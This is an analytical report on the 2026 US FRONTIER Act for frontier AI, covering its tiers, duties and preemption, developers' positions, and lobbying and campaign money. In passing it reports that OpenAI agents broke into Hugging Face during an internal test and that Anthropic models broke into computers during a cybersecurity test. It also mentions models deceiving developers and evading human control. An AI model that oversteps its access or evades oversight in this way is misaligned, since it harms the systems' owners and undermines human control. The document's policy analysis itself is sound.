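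It is less clear whether giving a model away counts as business. The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying", whether or not they pay, which fits a free download of the weights. But a foreign developer that only posts files on a website could argue that downloads by Americans don't by themselves mean it operates in American commerce. American courts generally presume that a federal law does not govern conduct abroad unless Congress clearly says so, which would help the developer's case.

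A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If a company matched its competitors' best models with only 8 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under the bill, and only Congress could change that. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the EU's threshold.

### Three tiers of duties

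The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company must meet both thresholds to enter a higher tier, where it also keeps the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents; obey emergency orders |
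| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

The risks in question are catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

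Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's intended uses and any assessments of catastrophic risk, though the bill does not seem to require companies in the lowest tier to make such assessments. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

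A large developer would also have to publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its weights and decides whether to release a model. Each year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company would check whether it had followed the framework. The company could not develop or operate a frontier model without registering and paying a fee. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a registration, so this requirement is not the licence Altman proposed in 2023.

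The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would also examine models that the company uses only internally.

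If the IVO recommends changes, the company has 14 days to explain what it will do. The bill sets fines for failing to respond but does not itself require the company to follow the recommendations, although later regulations could require this in some cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objects that this lets the developer decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The emergency powers answer part of this objection. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, whichever tier its developer was in. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of imminent risk. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per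 day, and people who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

For most other violations, the maximum penalty is $1 million per day. A single violation would have to last 600 days to cost as much as the EU's maximum fine for a model provider with a turnover of $20 billion.

### Three invented developers

Suppose that three companies have the following figures for the past 36 months.

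| | San Francisco company | Hangzhou company | Paris company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 3 × 10^26 operations, weights private | 1.5 × 10^26 operations, weights published | 2 × 10^26 operations, weights private |
| Revenue | $40 billion | $200 million | $3 billion |
| AI development spending | $60 billion | $600 million | $4 billion |
| Connection to the United States | Based there | Free downloads only | Business customers and a bank account |
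| Tier | Very large | Frontier developer, if downloads count as commerce | Large |

The San Francisco company would have every duty in the bill. The Paris company would have every duty except the IVO assessment, which it would also need if its revenue rose above $5 billion and its spending reached $10 billion.

The Hangzhou company would have to publish a report on its model, report incidents and obey emergency orders, but would not need a framework or an audit. An American start-up with the same revenue and spending would have the same duties. The San Francisco company could reasonably complain that a competitor with a similar model has fewer duties, but the difference is due to the competitor's size, not its nationality.

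The bill's tiers depend on revenue and spending, which are only a rough guide to danger. A laboratory that spent $3 billion before it sold anything would stay in the lowest tier because it would have too little revenue for a higher one. The bill also counts the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer could not escape a higher tier simply by moving its research to a sister company. However, the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". A developer could argue that a parent company that owns it directly doesn't count, though the sponsors probably did not intend this.

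The spending test could also favour foreign companies, because it counts only money "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". Suppose $3.5 billion of the Paris company's $4 billion went to French staff and French data centres. The company could argue that this spending was not American commerce and that only the remaining $500 million counts, which would put it in the lowest tier. The government could reply that the money paid for a product sold to Americans. An American company could seldom make the same argument about its spending at home. Congress could remove the doubt by counting worldwide spending.

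### Gaps in the law and problems of enforcement

Congress could close some of these gaps by letting the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold, stating that free downloads count as commerce, or dropping the revenue test. Other foreign companies would have legal duties but might ignore them.

The Attorney General would have to go to court to collect a fine. That would be practical against the Paris company but, as in the EU, not against a company like the one in Hangzhou, which has no local assets or revenue. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the bill doesn't require foreign developers to appoint a local representative. Large developers would have to name contacts when they register, but those contacts could live anywhere. The Hangzhou company would not have to register.

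An emergency order, like an EU recall, could do little about weights that people had already downloaded. It would cover modified copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it would bind only the developer, related companies, and people who know about the order and act together with them. The order might bind an American website that kept hosting the weights after receiving notice, but probably not a Chicago business that had already downloaded the model and ran it independently.

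An American developer could therefore say, with some justification, that the bill would bind Chinese competitors less effectively than American ones. If it wants equal treatment, it could ask Congress to require foreign developers to appoint an American representative, or to impose duties on websites that distribute frontier weights. Neither change would require lighter duties for the American developer.

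### What states could no longer require

In return for these duties, section 9(b) of the House of Representatives bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and reports of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. A state could still argue that duties it enacted before the federal law are not "new."

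States could still enforce general laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also sue developers under the federal law if they had opted in to receive incident or assessment reports.

A Utah bill, HB 286, helps show which state rules Section 9(b) would block. The bill failed in 2026, but its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, if they ran popular chatbots, publish plans to protect children. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. Section 9(b) would block the requirements for safety plans and incident reports as far as they concern catastrophic risk. The requirement for child protection plans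 would survive, and the right of whistleblowers to sue probably would too, since neither falls within the three areas.

The preemption clause would block more state rules than the federal duties replace. The duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the clause protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model. A company that trained a dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duties under the bill, and a state could not require it to disclose the model's catastrophic risks.

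Some frontier developers could lose duties they already have. Suppose a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. California requires it to publish a framework because its revenue exceeds $500 million. The federal bill would place it in the lowest tier because it spent less than $1 billion, so it would no longer need a framework under either law.

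The bill would also leave a gap by limiting state laws before some of its own requirements took effect. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, the limit on state laws would begin that day, as would the duty to publish reports on new models. Large developers would not need a framework or an audit until 1 March 2028. The Under Secretary would have until 28 August 2027 to write the rules for licensing IVOs, and very large developers would have a year to hire one after the first was licensed and ready to take work. If the first was ready in January 2028, they might not need to hire one until January 2029. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same criticism and expects the market for IVOs to take years to set up.

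Under the July bill, state duties could end before their federal replacements begin, so a company's support for the bill does not show whether the company wanted federal safeguards or mainly relief from state law.

### From the June draft to the November outline

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Its main frontier duties applied to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft also covered other subjects, including education, research and cybersecurity. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

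Capitol Releases, citing Trahan's office, reports that the sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions to narrow their effect on state law and strengthen auditing and reporting. The new spending test could cover a company that invests heavily but has little revenue, such as one that has spent $2 billion over three years and takes in $200 million a year. The June draft would have left that company out of its large tier.

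| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those on how developers build AI models | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only those less protective than the federal law |
| How long | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date | Full text not yet published |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Broader reporting |
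| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months for large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; IVO as well for very large ones | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |

*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports the 15-day deadline. The draft's limit on state law was broader than the July bill's. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The July bill would probably leave most of that law in place because the summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk.

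But the July bill also removed the three-year limit. Under the June draft, the freeze on state laws and the federal auditing duties would have expired together, so Congress would have had to decide again. The July bill would limit the states for as long as it remained law. People sometimes confuse the two texts in public debate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 1 December Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the proposed frontier act, an objection that fits the June draft but not the July bill.

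Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The revision replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

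Deciding which law is more protective may be hard, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. If Utah passed HB 286, its 15-day deadline for incident reports would be weaker than the federal 72 hours, but its safety-plan requirement could cover a company that earns $600 million a year and falls below the federal spending test. A court that compared the laws provision by provision could strike down the deadline and keep the safety-plan requirement. A court that compared them as a whole would have to weigh the weaker deadline against the broader coverage.

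The change matters for the universality argument because a floor would keep the federal duties on every competitor but bring back some of the patchwork of state laws. A company that mainly wants its rivals bound would lose little, since a stricter state law would usually bind the rivals that operate there too, while one that mainly wants a single rulebook would lose much of what the July bill offered. Trahan's revision also adds duties, so a company that supported the July bill and opposed the revision might be objecting to those duties rather than to the floor.

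### Other bills in Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the same Congress, would treat the three invented companies more alike. All three would have to join its federal testing programme before releasing their models in American commerce, and the Hangzhou company's low spending would not exempt it.

Other House proposals would do less or are at an earlier stage. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal officials track how far AI systems can improve themselves, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. It appears to put no safety duties on developers. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act.

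### The position in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and also to its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join the other parts of the June package for a floor vote in December. As of early December, neither chamber appears to have passed it.

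The November midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January. Lau and colleagues put the majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trahan will therefore be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. According to the Politico report, she may go ahead without him because he has not yet agreed to her changes.

Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce either version of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan could probably get a bill through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, she would normally need 60 votes to end debate, including at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto the bill, and his administration has wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Obernolte's support would be valuable both in the Senate and with Trump, but floor preemption may be the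 hardest part for him to accept.

Trahan has promised the full text of her revision but had not published it by the end of November. Until she does, companies can support its principles or the provisions she has described, but not its text. A company's endorsement of the July bill does not mean it accepts a federal floor.

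## Which developers backed the federal bills of 2026?

No leading developer appears to have endorsed the whole FRONTIER Act in the four months after Obernolte and Trahan introduced it. OpenAI backed one part, the independent verification of the largest developers. Anthropic published its own proposal, which is stricter than the bill in some ways, but does not appear to have said whether Congress should pass the bill. The table shows where each company stood in early December, on the same scale used for other texts.

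| Developer | Position on the FRONTIER Act | Most relevant statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Backs a provision | Said in September that it could support independent verification |
| Anthropic | Backs the principle | Asked in June for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases |
| Google | Silent | The head of its AI laboratory proposed an industry-funded oversight body in July |
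| Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Amazon | Silent | None known |

A company listed as silent may have spoken to the sponsors in private or made a statement that drew little attention. None of the seven companies appears to have taken a public position on the June draft or on Trahan's November revision.

### OpenAI: a blueprint, then one provision

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The blueprint, which Khan reproduces with her comments, would require companies to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect unreleased weights. Large frontier developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. Once CAISI, the federal testing centre, had enough expertise and staff, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

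OpenAI wanted CAISI to recommend safeguards and "not to approve or block deployments". In 2023, Altman had told the Senate that an agency should be able to revoke a company's licence. OpenAI was asking for a weaker regulator than Altman had proposed, although it described the regulator's duties in more detail.

OpenAI also set no date for the evaluations to begin. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. Khan expects the centre to be limited more by a shortage of experts, who can earn more at AI companies, than by the price of computing.

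On 9 September, Lehane called for mandatory national requirements and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He mentioned "several serious frontier safety proposals" without naming any, and wrote that OpenAI would "expect to support legislation that materially raises the safety bar". He supported legislation in principle, but OpenAI could still decide that any particular bill didn't raise the bar enough.

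Lehane asked for a law that would make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning that a model pursues a goal in ways that violate people's intentions. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists a mandatory test of a model's alignment before deployment among OpenAI's requests. Lehane's post, however, describes that test as something OpenAI introduced for its own Astra model before using the model more widely inside the company.

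OpenAI became more specific within a week. Lehane discussed the FRONTIER Act's verification provision with one of the bill's sponsors on 14 September and told reporters that OpenAI had made clear it could support the provision, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA*, which draws on a Politico report. The next day, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company "supports parts of" the bill. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outsiders to assess developers' work.

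CBS News describes the provision OpenAI accepted as an audit, while Diario Libre describes it as an assessment by independent verification organizations (IVOs). The bill contains both. If Diario Libre is right, OpenAI accepted the more demanding check, which would almost certainly apply to OpenAI itself.

OpenAI had to change its position only slightly to accept the bill. The June blueprint had already proposed regular technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations, covering internal uses of powerful models, the security of the weights and how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI's support still means more than its earlier general statements because the bill specifies which companies would need an IVO, what the IVO could see and how often it would report.

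OpenAI does not appear to have said what it thinks of the rest of the bill. It may dislike the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers. The June blueprint ruled out a blocking power for CAISI, though it didn't discuss emergencies. OpenAI might also have wanted to wait for amendments or keep some bargaining power.

Other organizations supported the bill while asking for changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute praised it as the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because one clause displaced too much state law, and endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed that clause, according to Capitol Releases. OpenAI could have done the same. Lehane himself had written that "we cannot let the perfect become the enemy of the good".

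### Anthropic: stricter rules, but no known position on the bill

Anthropic made its proposals on 10 June, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a longer policy document. The essay compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Under the proposals, outside experts would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

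The policy document is less definite about this power. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, offers several designs, and suggests that legislators could begin with a lighter one. Under one design, an agency could act against a developer in four situations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
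- The evaluator was not qualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer or evaluator found that a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, forbid the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first and bar it from acting on its own opinion of the risk. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, so that no company gained or lost for unrelated reasons.

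Two years earlier, Anthropic had resisted similar powers in California's SB 1047, including the power to sue before any harm had occurred. It now proposed an agency that could bring such lawsuits. Amodei said the risks had been too uncertain in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules, so Anthropic had supported transparency laws first. He thought Anthropic's Mythos model had since proved that AI could threaten national security. This looks more like a real change of view than most corporate reversals, because it followed new evidence and covered duties the company used to oppose. The proposal also went further than the Trump administration wanted.

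Anthropic thinks Congress should preempt state laws only if it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's proposal. Even then, federal law should replace state rules only in areas that Congress explicitly chooses, such as the testing of covered models. A company that followed the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act probably doesn't meet those terms. The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only when catastrophe was imminent, not whenever an evaluator found a significant remaining risk. The bill would also limit state laws before some of its federal duties took effect. These would be good reasons for Anthropic to withhold its endorsement or ask for amendments, but the company does not appear to have given them publicly.

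The floor preemption in Trahan's November revision should address much of Anthropic's concern. Amodei called for a federal floor the same month, but that does not mean he accepts the rest of the bill.

A federal floor would also be less uniform than the single federal approach that Amodei had once called Anthropic's "longstanding position". By 2026, Anthropic seemed willing to accept some differences between state rules in return for stricter regulation.

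Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic supported three federal bills on chip export controls (the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act) and was leaving a trade association that had lobbied against them. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. These bills would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors without adding to its own safety duties, so its support doesn't show what burdens it would accept. But that support makes its silence on the FRONTIER Act harder to explain as a general reluctance to take sides on legislation.

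### How the proposals compare with the bill

The differences show what each company was willing to put in writing, but they are not objections to the FRONTIER Act, because both companies published their proposals before the House sponsors introduced it.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties for those with high revenue and spending | Frontier developers; the audit duty covers only "large" ones; no figures | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
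| Outside checks | Yearly audit; IVO for the very largest | Yearly audit; regular technical assessments; federal evaluation before release | Regular independent evaluation, with a published review |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | None for the federal evaluator | Yes, with several possible designs |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | Required, with no deadline | Within 15 days |
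| State laws | No new duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Congress overrides laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place | Congress leaves them alone unless federal law is strong enough |

OpenAI's proposal is stricter than Anthropic's framework in one respect, because it would require a federal body to evaluate the most capable models before each major release. Anthropic would require developers to engage an evaluator regularly, and hopes a government agency could eventually do this work. But OpenAI would let a developer release a model whatever the evaluation found.

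Anthropic's proposed thresholds would cover some companies that the bill misses, such as one that trained a dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations and earned $600 million a year from AI. Anthropic also suggests that Congress might later add a threshold based on capabilities, which would help if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

But Anthropic's proposal would exempt some competitors that the House bill covers. It would cover the San Francisco and Paris companies in the earlier example because they are large enough. The Hangzhou company is too small, so it would have no duties under the proposal, whereas the bill might place it in the lowest tier.

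The exemption would apply equally to an American company of the same size. It suggests that Anthropic was not insisting on the same rules for every competitor with a powerful model, since a company that did would probably have based every duty on the model's capabilities rather than the developer's finances.

OpenAI gave no figures, so nobody can tell which of the three invented companies its proposal would cover. Khan points out that the proposed duty to report incidents would also have little effect on open-weight models, which other people run on their own computers. OpenAI could have suggested duties for the websites and cloud companies that host such models.

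Neither company's June proposal clearly covered the kind of incident that soon became the main public concern. OpenAI's proposal limited incident reports to deployed models, but its agents were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face in July. By September, OpenAI had asked California to cover such breaches. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones to include.

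Anthropic's definition has a similar gap, because it would count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it caused death or bodily injury. The other categories cover stolen or maliciously altered weights, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A model that broke into a company's computers during a cybersecurity test without injuring anyone would probably not qualify. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had done this.

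Anthropic asked for stronger penalties than the sponsors did, with fines that increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. The bill's usual maximum is $1 million per day whatever the company's size, which would matter far less to Google than to a start-up.

### Did Anthropic and Google support the same audits?

Diario Libre's article doesn't justify its headline, which said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, all supported mandatory external audits. The article credits Politico only with the news about OpenAI. For the other two companies, it relies on the news agency AFP. OpenAI had told AFP that the three were working together to create a body to oversee AI risks. A company can help create such a body without wanting Congress to require audits.

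The claim is roughly right about Anthropic, but for a different reason. In its June framework, Anthropic asks legislators to require independent evaluation. That request supports the principle but does not amount to support for the FRONTIER Act.

Google's position is less clear. In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. He thought it would need technical experts, a lot of computing power and a lot of money, probably mostly from the industry. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency oversees it. An AI version with the same legal backing could bind every developer in the American market. Without that backing, a developer could refuse to join, or could leave when the rules became expensive.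 Diario Libre's account does not say which version Hassabis had in mind.

Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. The report does not connect his remark to any particular developer, so it is not evidence of what Google or any other individual company supported.

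### The companies that stayed silent

Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying* five days after she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. It quoted praise for the bill from people at nine organizations, none of them a frontier developer. The organizations included think tanks, campaign groups and Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. A researcher at the Institute for Law & AI called the act the best AI safety bill "ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

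The list alone is weak evidence, because the sponsors chose whom to quote and might have thought that praise from AI companies would make the bill look too friendly to industry. Critics had already attacked the June draft on those grounds. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union call it "a giveaway to the AI industry". A developer's lawyers might also have needed more than five days to study the text, though by December the companies had had ample time.

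Google's and Meta's silence is more noticeable because in 2025 Meta supported federal preemption and Google called for federal leadership. The July bill included some of both. Scott Peters, one of its Democratic sponsors, praised it as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Jay Obernolte's office. If fragmented rules were the companies' main concern, they had a good reason to support the bill, or at least to say what was wrong with it.

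The developers that stayed silent on the bill may have disliked its audits and emergency powers, expected it to fail, or hoped for a version with fewer duties. They may also have been negotiating privately, so their silence doesn't show that they opposed the bill.

Little is known about what the developers thought of another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before.

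The bill would give the government a power that Anthropic supports in principle and that OpenAI did not want to give CAISI. Neither company appears to have responded to the bill, though their responses would be informative. The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, including some that worry its sponsors. Congress could include these incidents without extending the bill to more companies.

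### A voluntary accord in place of a law?

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The six companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise the work, the Associated Press reported that month. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

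The agreement applied only to developers that signed it, and a signatory could drop its auditor without paying a fine. Still, a company that has agreed to an outside auditor can't easily argue that such audits are impossible. If it later opposed the FRONTIER Act's audits, it would have to object to their cost or details, or to the government's power to enforce them.

Lehane had written 20 days earlier that industry-led standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, although OpenAI was ready to start on the standards "with or without government support". He was writing about a project among the laboratories, not about the accord, but the same reasoning would apply to both. Amodei set out principles for a federal law in November, so he evidently did not think the accord had made one unnecessary. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have said whether they saw the accord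 as a substitute for legislation.

A voluntary agreement can also help legislators. In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place in their companies. A member of Trahan's staff then told Politico that the promises were an important signal and that the following weeks would determine how they became rules for the whole industry, according to Diario Libre. More than two months later, Congress had not passed any such rules.

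### Would the proposals burden rivals?

When Anthropic published its proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse the company of using strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". Khan makes a similar but more detailed criticism of OpenAI. She describes its audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to become a frontier developer. She argues that nobody can judge OpenAI's promise to protect innovation until the company says where the threshold lies and who pays for compliance.

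The threshold affects how heavily a fixed cost falls on the smallest covered companies. Suppose that outside evaluation costs every covered company $20 million a year. The San Francisco company would pay about 0.15 percent of its roughly $13 billion in yearly revenue. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company covered because of its revenue would pay less than 4 percent of that revenue, and one covered because of its research spending would pay less than 2 percent of that spending. The smallest company subject to the bill's yearly audit spends about $333 million a year on AI, so it would pay 6 percent of that amount. The cost would be a greater burden for smaller companies, but it probably would not keep out a company that could already afford to spend so much.

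Delays might harm a newcomer more than fees would. OpenAI proposed a deadline after which a developer could release its model without the government's evaluation. The deadline would protect start-ups, and OpenAI itself, from a slow regulator, but the public would lose the evaluation when the regulator was busiest.

The companies mainly reply that their proposals exempt small developers. Lehane wrote that federal rules should not weaken competition or entrench incumbents, and that such rules would reduce the concentration of power because frontier laboratories now largely set their own. Anthropic's financial thresholds serve the same purpose. Anthropic also suggested that the government or a common industry fund pay evaluators, which could lower new entrants' costs if larger companies contributed more.

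Those suggestions count somewhat against the view that the companies want to raise their rivals' costs. So does Anthropic's proposal to base fines on worldwide revenue, which would cost the leaders most. But exempting companies far behind the frontier does the leaders little harm, since such companies hardly threaten them. Better evidence would be how the leaders treated a competitor that had just crossed the threshold, for example whether they supported an offer from Congress to pay for that company's first evaluations.

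## Did political money and trade associations follow the stated positions?

Lobbying and election campaigns cost millions of dollars, so they are better evidence of what a company wants from Congress than a press release calling for federal rules, which costs almost nothing. In 2026, Anthropic's spending largely matched its statements, because it gave tens of millions of dollars to a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its president helped fund a campaign against the legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law OpenAI later said it had supported.

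### What lobbying reports reveal

Companies that lobby the federal government must file a report every quarter. They must list the issues and bills they discussed, the offices they contacted and the cost, but they don't have to say which side they took.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists more than a dozen bills. The entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act reads only "matters related to export controls and distillation" (distillation means training one model on another's output). Anthropic publicly supports that bill, but the form doesn't show this. The entry for the GUARD Act is just as neutral and doesn't show which side Anthropic took.

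Anthropic did not name the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, in the lobbying report it filed on 20 July. Its lobbyists may not have discussed the draft in the first four weeks after its release, or Anthropic may have counted the work under a general heading such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". The draft's lack of a bill number probably isn't the reason, because Anthropic listed another bill without one. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, three days after Anthropic filed the report.

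The lobbying reports for July to September were the first that could have named H.R. 9925. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Anthropic lobbied on child safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres, while OpenAI lobbied on frameworks for safety oversight, among other topics. Those frameworks could include the FRONTIER Act, but Infobae does not mention the bill and may omit some bills listed in the filings. Even a filing that named the bill would not settle much, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions.

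OpenAI also lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. This topic fits the universality argument better than most of the others, since antitrust law can make it risky for rivals to agree on common safeguards. But such protection would only allow companies to cooperate, without binding any that refused.

Semafor reported that on 3 June Altman met House Speaker Mike Johnson and several leading Democrats to promote OpenAI's blueprint, which includes a mandatory federal evaluation of the most capable models. The reported purpose of the meetings matched OpenAI's public position, though outsiders don't know what he said in private.

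Fortune (2026) reported in April that the two companies were backing opposing Illinois bills on liability for extreme disasters, and that OpenAI's preferred bill would not hold frontier developers liable for some mass deaths and injuries. Since that bill would have protected frontier developers in general, OpenAI was seeking lighter liability for itself and its competitors, rather than equal treatment.

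Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI spent about $3.7 million, based on figures from Infobae and Quartz (2026). Far more money went toward that year's elections.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Stan attributes the spending to two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Meta and Anthropic also set up their own committees.

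| Group | Main known donors | Whose money | Reported size | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Mostly personal, as far as is known | $125 million raised | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic; Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself | Company and personal | $80 million raised by its nonprofit | Stronger safeguards and more government oversight |
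| Meta's two super PACs | Meta | Company | "Tens of millions" pledged for one | Candidates who favour AI innovation, including at state level |
| AnthroPAC | Anthropic's employees | Personal, up to $5,000 each per year | Not known | Candidates from both parties |

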